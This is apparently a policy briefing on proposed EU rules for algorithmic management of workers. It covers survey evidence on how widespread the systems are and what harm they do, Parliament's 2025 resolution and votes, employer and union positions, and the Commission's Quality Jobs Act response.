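Suppose a picker on a one-year contract scores 61 out of 100, based on scanner data. The software puts everyone below 65 on a list of contracts not to renew. A manager approves the list, and the picker is out of work when the contract ends.

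The GDPR already gives the picker access to the score and the data behind it. If the manager approved the list without really reviewing it, the picker can also demand under Article 22 that a person reconsider the decision. From December 2027, the AI Act will add a right to notice and perhaps an explanation, but not if the software only divided picks by hours.

Equality law helps if the score was low because of, say, a disability or pregnancy. But EU law gives workers no general right to have a contract renewed, or to be told why it wasn't. A study for Parliament's research service, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), concluded that EU law also doesn't explicitly require employers to consult staff before introducing such a system.

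Under the resolution, the picker would have learned about the system on the first day of work. In a large enough warehouse, the employer would have had to consult workers' representatives before installing the system. Whether or not the software used AI, a person would have had to make the decision about the contract, and the picker could have demanded an explanation and a review. If the explanation showed that the scanner had counted 40 minutes a day of helping new colleagues as idle time, the picker could contest that count, and the representatives would have grounds for requesting a review of the whole system.

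The picker might still not get the job back. An accurate low score infringes no right, and an inaccurate one may not either if national law lets the employer decline to renew the contract for almost any reason. The employer would only have to explain the decision in "reasonable time", which could be after the contract has ended. The hourly target could stay as high as before if it did not endanger health.

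In the resolution, Parliament warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, and says that oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise". The overseer would need competence, training and the authority to overrule the system. But, like the Platform Work Directive, the recommendations set no minimum for what the manager has to examine, and they let the manager who approved a decision also review it. A manager could approve 200 names in an hour, spending an average of 18 seconds on each, and the employer could still say that a trained person had been free to disagree. Employers would not have to record how often managers overrule the software, although inspectors would probably want that figure first.

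### How common the systems are

Parliament put the share of EU companies using at least one form of algorithmic management at between a quarter and 80 per cent. The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management* (2025), which covers the period up to September 2023 and presents "over one-quarter" as a figure that "can be argued". The higher figure comes from an OECD survey of managers. The Commission's study also reports a Delphi survey, which puts structured rounds of questions to experts. They considered annual growth of 3 to 6 per cent over ten years most likely.

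De Micheli and colleagues compared four surveys from 2024 and found an even lower number, which Parliament left out:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU workplace safety agency | Firms in all 27 EU countries | 14.5% of firms |
| OECD | Firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% of firms |
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers in all 27 EU countries | 42.3% of workers |
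| Special Eurobarometer | Workers in all 27 EU countries | 51.3% of workers |

The two company surveys put the share of German firms using algorithmic management at 16.5 and 78 per cent. De Micheli and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the questions. The safety agency asked firms about using "machines, systems or computers" to monitor performance. The OECD asked about 15 kinds of tool and counted software that partly automates a task. It also left out the smallest firms, which are the least likely to use these systems. A company counts as a user even if the software manages only a few of its staff.

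The OECD's 79 per cent largely reflects fairly ordinary software. About 69 per cent of the European firms used a tool for giving instructions, which includes planning shifts, and 44 per cent tracked working time. Only 15 per cent monitored the speed of work, and 6 per cent monitored the content or tone of conversations and emails.

Surveys of workers do not settle the matter. Denmark has the highest share in the working conditions survey, at 70.1 per cent, but is below the EU average in the Eurobarometer. The two surveys rank countries quite differently, which we would not expect if one were simply stricter than the other.

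Parliament and Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the working conditions survey, report different figures from it. Parliament says that a computer program monitors 26.5 per cent of workers and assigns tasks to 27.4 per cent. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) gives 19 and 18 per cent, and adds that a program sets the hours of 10 per cent. Eurofound counted only employees, but that can't explain the whole difference. The self-employed are roughly one in seven EU workers, so a program would have to monitor the performance of more than 70 per cent of them to account for the gap in the monitoring figures. Perhaps the two calculations used different cut-offs for a "yes".

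None of these numbers is good enough to estimate how many people a law would cover, but they suggest that algorithmic management is common well outside warehouses. De Micheli and colleagues found the highest exposure in financial services, at 69 per cent of workers, so an insurance office is at least as typical a setting for it as a warehouse.

### Evidence of harm

The best numbers on harm also come from the working conditions survey. De Micheli and colleagues compared workers with and without algorithmic management in the same country, sector and occupation, adjusting for age, sex, education, migrant background, firm size, contract type and part-time work.

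| Outcome | Share of all workers | Difference with algorithmic management |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 23.9% | +6.2 points |
| Work is bad for health | 26.9% | +4.8 points |
| Can get an hour off | 67.7% | −6.3 points |
| Good work–life balance | 84.1% | −2.4 points |
| Enough rest between workdays | 82.6% | −2.3 points |
| Autonomy at work | 49.6% | −2.0 points (not significant) |

These are associations from a survey that questioned people only once. Companies may install monitoring where work is already hectic, or stressed workers may be more likely to notice it. The adjustments reduce the first problem but can't remove it, because two warehouses in the same sector can run at very different speeds.

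The result for autonomy is awkward because loss of autonomy is one of the most common complaints about algorithmic management systems. The paper's summary nevertheless lists autonomy among the things that would measurably deteriorate as use of these systems spreads.

That projection is more a scenario than a forecast. De Micheli and colleagues averaged the three countries with the highest exposure in each industry and assumed that every other country would close half the gap to that average. This would raise EU exposure from 42.3 to 55.5 per cent. Multiplying the extra 13.2 points by the 6.2-point difference in stress gives an increase in stress of about 0.8 points, from 23.9 to 24.7 per cent. The effect across the whole workforce is small even though the calculation treats the association as entirely causal.

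Eurofound found that job strain, where a job's demands exceed resources such as autonomy and support, was higher among employees subject to algorithmic management. The link was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for task allocation. In jobs that were already strained, monitoring was associated with somewhat more exhaustion and work–family conflict than strain and monitoring would separately predict. These data come from the same survey as the stress figures, so they don't independently confirm them. They do suggest that a law should focus more on monitoring than on software that allocates tasks, but Parliament's recommendations draw little distinction between the two.

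In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers said that algorithmic management improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about it. Some 28 per cent were troubled by unclear accountability for wrong decisions, 27 per cent could not follow the system's logic, and 27 per cent thought workers' health was inadequately protected. These are opinions rather than measured effects, though managers have little obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of their own systems.

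Case studies also show how algorithmic management can harm workers. One from Sweden describes a transport scheduling system that optimised pick-ups and drop-offs without leaving drivers time for food or toilet breaks. It is hard to explain this by saying that stressed workers notice monitoring more, but a single case can't show how often such problems occur.

### Would these rules help?

The Eurobarometer figures that Parliament cites support the information duty. Fewer than half of people in work said their employer had told them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18 per cent had received a detailed explanation, yet more than half of employers and managers believed they had informed their staff. A written notice would directly address this lack of information, even if it did not reduce stress.

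The evidence for the right to challenge decisions is weaker. The working conditions survey asked workers under algorithmic management whether their employer had a formal procedure for contesting or reviewing its decisions. De Micheli and colleagues found that the disadvantage in getting an hour off disappeared where employers had such a procedure, but that stress, health, rest, work–life balance and autonomy were not clearly better. This is again only an association, and companies with the worst systems may be the most likely to need a complaints procedure. The survey also did not measure whether review corrects wrong decisions, which might be enough to make it worth having.

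Parliament argues for consultation by asserting that involving workers "significantly" improves acceptance of new technology. De Micheli and colleagues cite research from industriAll Europe, a trade union federation, that found better experiences with AI where workers had training and a say through their representatives. That is plausible, but the federation has an interest in that finding. Companies that consult their staff may also be better employers in other ways, which could explain the result.

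De Micheli and colleagues then compared three options for the EU: a non-binding recommendation, amendments to existing directives, and a new directive. They rated the benefit for workers as "small+" for the recommendation and "medium++" for either kind of binding law, and expected a new directive to cost companies and governments less than amending several existing ones. They considered it infeasible to quantify the effects, so the ratings are their own judgements and they give no estimate in euros.

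Their new directive also differs from Parliament's request. It would cover the solo self-employed and extend consultation to small firms. Employers would have to keep a register of their systems and, before using them, assess their effects on fundamental rights, working time and discrimination, as well as health. The "medium++" rating therefore applies to a considerably stronger law than Parliament asked for.

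## Who supports a new law, who opposes it, and how has the Commission responded?

Unions want a binding EU law on algorithmic management, while employer organisations want no new law. A large majority in Parliament supports EU action, but members are less united on whether it must be legislation. The Commission has promised a proposal but has not committed to its form.

### The votes in Parliament

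The Employment Committee debated Buła's draft on 15 July 2025 without voting on it. All the groups supported some kind of regulatory framework, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, even the conservative ECR, many of whose members had opposed Parliament's mandate on platform work. The ECR's speaker, Francesco Torselli of Italy, wanted employers to keep workers constantly informed and asked who owns the data. Irena Joveva, a Slovenian member of Renew, announced amendments on trade unions and real-time monitoring. Leïla Chaibi of The Left wanted the law to cover apprentices, trainees and people in the grey area between employment and self-employment.

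The committee adopted the report, which called for a directive, on 11 November by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*). The full Parliament adopted it on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Support fell from 80 per cent of those voting in committee to 69 per cent in plenary. Opposition also fell, but abstentions rose from 8 to 24 per cent.

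The request received 90 more votes than the 361 it needed. The social democrats, Renew, the Greens and The Left have only about 310 seats between them, so they needed votes from the European People's Party (EPP) or groups further right. This gave the EPP a good deal of influence over the wording.

### How a "legislative proposal" became a "proposal"

The EPP used that influence to remove the word "legislative" from the request. This was awkward for Buła, an EPP member who had told the committee in July that a directive was "the most appropriate instrument". Agence Europe first missed the change, then reported in a correction that the vote had weakened the committee's text.

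The amendment has limited legal effect. Article 225 lets Parliament request "any appropriate proposal", so the request is valid without the adjective. The Commission still had to answer it, though it never had to accept Parliament's choice of instrument. The annex still describes rights and duties that only binding law could create.

Parliament made a political concession when it departed from the committee's wording, which plainly asked for more than a recommendation. The Commission could now propose a Council recommendation, which governments are free to ignore, and argue that it had delivered the "proposal" Parliament wanted.

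Later summaries often miss this. Pape's July 2026 briefing for Parliament's own members says that Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management. It also says that Parliament called for one in a January 2026 resolution on "just transition" (help for workers through green and digital restructuring), but BusinessEurope (2026) maintains that Parliament rejected that call. The briefing may be describing the committee's version in both cases.

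### Does existing law already cover the problem?

BusinessEurope, the main confederation of European employers, says the EU already has a "comprehensive regulatory framework" and further requirements are unnecessary. It lists ten laws that govern AI at work, including the GDPR, the AI Act and directives on working time, safety and equal treatment.

Aloisi and De Stefano reply that these laws leave gaps between them in ordinary workplaces, and that privacy law was not designed for collective oversight of working conditions.

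Supporters of a new law have the stronger argument, partly because of what BusinessEurope itself writes. BusinessEurope counts the Platform Work Directive among the laws already governing AI at work, but rejects it as a model because it was "designed for a very specific type of companies". It also warns that new rules would disrupt established processes because algorithmic management extends "beyond AI applications". If so, the AI Act can't cover all of those processes. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) cites an OECD survey which found that most algorithmic management tools are not AI.

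The same survey contains a better argument for the employers. About 67 per cent of American firms use software to sanction workers, against 4 per cent in Europe. Stan attributes the difference to the law. If so, existing European rules may already be preventing one of the harshest uses of such software, though the comparison can't separate the effect of law from that of unions or management habits. The figures also don't cover targets and scheduling, which can make a job worse without any formal sanction.

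Employers' own proposals mostly aim to make the current rules easier to follow. BusinessEurope suggests a single tool setting out all the legal requirements for AI and algorithmic management at work. In its *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026), the German employers' confederation BDA wants cross-references between the GDPR, the AI Act and labour law, so that companies do not have to meet overlapping duties separately. The digital industry association Bitkom, which has no formal role in the consultation, also puts streamlining first in its paper *Quality Jobs Act* (2026).

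These ideas are reasonable and would help a small employer work out which notice to send. But a guide to the existing rules would not give a warehouse picker a right to an explanation if those rules don't include one.

Aloisi and De Stefano want more than Parliament requested. Employers would have to assess risks to equality, autonomy and collective rights, as well as to health, before introducing a system and throughout its use. They would have to suspend harmful systems. They would remain responsible for software they bought, and the vendor would also be accountable for its flaws. Human review would have to be independent, which would close a gap in Parliament's text that lets managers review their own decisions.

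### Would a law hurt small firms and slow the use of AI?

BusinessEurope expects new requirements to delay AI, widen the productivity gap with other regions and undo the gains from simplifying EU digital rules. It contrasts expected 2025 growth of 0.9 per cent in the EU with 2.0 per cent in the United States, and asks for minimal compliance costs for small firms.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about cause and effect. The Commission describes good jobs as an "enabler" of competitiveness. BusinessEurope calls that misleading and argues that competitive companies create good jobs. BDA's *Position paper on the European Commission’s proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) makes the same argument. BusinessEurope cites the criticism of regulatory burdens in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, while the Commission cites the same report's recommendation to create high-quality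 jobs. The causation could easily run both ways, and neither general claim is much help in estimating the cost of explaining a shift schedule.

BusinessEurope gives no estimate of that cost in its section on algorithmic management, and Parliament's research study has none either.

Buła replied to employers that a directive should not "add layers of bureaucracy", but Parliament did not exempt small firms. A blanket exemption would leave out many of the workplaces where a law might matter. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies already used AI or algorithmic management. Some 36 per cent named performance monitoring among their current applications.

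They also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. This is more direct evidence against a trade-off than growth rates are. But three firms is a very small sample, and companies willing to join such an experiment may be unusually good at consulting their staff.

BusinessEurope points out that 62 per cent of Europeans view robots and AI at work positively and that 70 per cent think they improve productivity. But in the same Eurobarometer survey, 84 per cent said that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

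The two sides' figures on job quality could both be true. BusinessEurope cites an older Eurofound survey in which 86 per cent of workers were satisfied with their working conditions. ETUC counters that nearly one in five have low-quality jobs, according to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs*. A law on minimum standards is mainly for that minority.

### Is consultation enough, or should employers have to bargain?

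Parliament asked for consultation, after which an employer can go ahead without agreement. Aloisi and De Stefano consider this too weak. They argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it, so collective bargaining should cover its design and introduction.

BusinessEurope also praises dialogue between employers and unions. It says these social partners "must be trusted" to find solutions that suit a company or sector, and that binding law would ignore their contractual freedom. It strongly opposes a mandatory threshold for the share of workers under collective agreements, an idea it attributes to the Commission's first consultation document.

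In a 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation, ETUC and BusinessEurope both endorsed keeping humans "in control" of AI at work. ETUC now wants that principle in legislation, while BusinessEurope would leave it to voluntary arrangements. ETUC (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of six areas for binding rules.

The voluntary approach is weak because an employer has little reason to bargain over software it may install anyway. An insurance company with a strong union might negotiate over its claims scores, but one without a union has nobody to negotiate with. The collapse of the telework talks in 2023 also suggests that an EU-level agreement would be hard to reach. A duty to bargain would do little where there is no union, and it would fit poorly in countries where elected works councils, rather than unions, handle technology inside companies. Parliament's combination of consultation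 and individual rights at least gives something to workers without representatives.

### One EU rule or national systems?

BusinessEurope warns that EU rules on bargaining would disregard differences between national systems of industrial relations. Buła defended a directive, arguing that algorithmic management is "a horizontal problem that concerns the single market". Aloisi and De Stefano want a "common floor" of rights across sectors and technologies.

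A directive that set only minimum standards would answer part of the employers' objection, because countries could keep stronger rules and their own institutions, including Germany's works councils. But a German employer would have to negotiate with the works council and also issue the notices required by EU law, with perhaps little added protection for staff. The BDA's cross-references are an alternative to a directive, but including them in one could also reduce this duplication, if the directive let one document satisfy several laws.

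Governments may have reasons to resist a new law beyond those employers give. Pape notes that national differences over inspections, worker representation and bargaining tend to resurface whenever the Commission proposes employment law, most recently over minimum wages.

### What the Commission answered on 10 March 2026

The Commission answered Parliament a week before its three-month deadline. Maroš Šefčovič sent the letter to Parliament's president, according to the European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). He sent it instead of Mînzatu because he is the commissioner responsible for relations with other EU institutions.

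Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) quotes the letter at length. In the sentence most encouraging for Parliament, the Commission repeats its commitment to respond to resolutions under Article 225 "with a legislative act", using the adjective that the EPP had removed.

This commitment does not guarantee a directive. Von der Leyen made it in almost the same words in 2019, before taking office, yet when Parliament requested a directive on the right to disconnect in 2021, none followed. The current commitment is also conditional: the act must respect proportionality, subsidiarity (the EU acts only where national action is insufficient) and better law-making, "pending the conclusions" of the consultation of unions and employers.

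The Commission then stressed the need to enforce existing protections in all member states and clarify them further. It said it would consider "targeted complementary measures" only "where necessary", on matters that current rules do not cover. Any action would need clear added value and must not duplicate existing law, in particular the AI Act and the GDPR.

Employers could be fairly pleased with this emphasis on enforcement and clarification, which BusinessEurope had welcomed in January. Parliament's vote seems to have changed little in the Commission's language. Agence Europe reported before the vote that the tests of added value, consistency and no duplication had already appeared in the Commission's plans in December.

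But the Commission also accepted the main premise behind calls for a new law, which is that existing laws leave gaps. It wrote that the GDPR covers algorithmic management only partially, through the processing of personal data, and that the AI Act applies only to systems that count as AI. It added that neither law prevents the EU from adopting rules more favourable to workers. This position is closer to Aloisi and De Stefano's account of the gaps than to BusinessEurope's description of the existing framework as "comprehensive".

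An unnamed parliamentary source complained to Agence Europe of "real doublespeak". The complaint is fair in that the Commission promised a legislative act in general but not one on algorithmic management. But the Commission was still consulting the social partners and could hardly announce the result. That justification no longer applied once the second consultation closed in September.

### The Quality Jobs Act

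Before Parliament voted, the Commission had already chosen to act through the Quality Jobs Act, which von der Leyen announced in September 2025. On 4 December, thirteen days before the plenary vote, the Commission published a non-binding roadmap and opened the first consultation on the Act, which ran until 29 January 2026. Mînzatu said then that it was "too early" to name the legal instrument. The same day, Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green MEP, criticised the roadmap for lacking concrete commitments and demanded binding rules on algorithmic management, according to Groen's *Europe must deliver quality jobs for carbon-neutral economy* (2025).

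Twelve trade union organisations and 22 employer organisations took part. The European Commission (2025) had planned the second consultation for spring 2026 but did not open it until 20 July. It closed on 28 September.

The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) briefly states its aims for algorithmic management as more transparent and "human-centred" automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring. Some of Parliament's other requests correspond to aims the Commission listed under different headings.

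| Subject | What Parliament requested | What the Commission announced in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Written notice from the first working day | More transparent automated decisions |
| Human decisions | A person always decides on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline | More "human-centred" automated decisions |
| Monitoring | Bans on processing listed kinds of data | Protection from "excessive monitoring" |
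| Workers' representatives | Consultation on new systems and important updates | Social dialogue when companies adapt to a changing economy |
| Health | Assessment of risks from algorithmic management | Action on psychosocial hazards generally |
| Enforcement | Supervision by labour inspectorates | Stronger inspections and sanctions generally |

The Commission's aims point in the same direction as Parliament's requests, but they would allow a much weaker law. Software that dismisses people could be called human-centred if workers could have the decision reviewed afterwards. A ban on "excessive" monitoring would also leave room to argue about how much is too much, whereas Parliament would forbid employers to analyse workers' emotional states at all. The Commission's general aim on sanctions might go further than Parliament's requests, since Parliament did not specify any fines.

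In a reaction published by industriAll Europe, ETUC said that the consultation covered the right issues but that the Commission often identified non-legislative measures as options. ETUC's general secretary, Esther Lynch, said that promising to enforce existing rules or raise awareness "just does not cut it".

*The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) reports that in August the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose the package as one directive or several instruments. If it chooses one directive, a dispute over subcontracting could delay rules on algorithmic management that governments might otherwise accept, much as the dispute over employment status delayed the rules on platform work. BusinessEurope doubts that one initiative should tackle so many issues, but it would prefer simplification to a separate law on algorithms.

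The European Commission has promised that the Act will respect national systems, minimize administrative burdens and take particular account of small companies. Social democrats in Parliament held a conference on 14 October to press for binding rules (APA-OTS's *S&D-Konferenz zu hochwertigen Arbeitsplätzen* (2026)). A month later Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, feared that the political climate would weaken the reforms, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

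On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the Act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The next day, with the Act still unpublished, 800 workers from construction, transport, food and hospitality rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. Their demands concerned subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, according to the construction union federation EFBWW. The three federations behind the rally said their "one test" of the Act would be whether it contained binding rules on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. The test did not include algorithmic management, even though one of the federations represents workers in transport and logistics. Unions may therefore put less pressure on the Commission over a weak chapter on algorithmic management than over a weak one on subcontracting.
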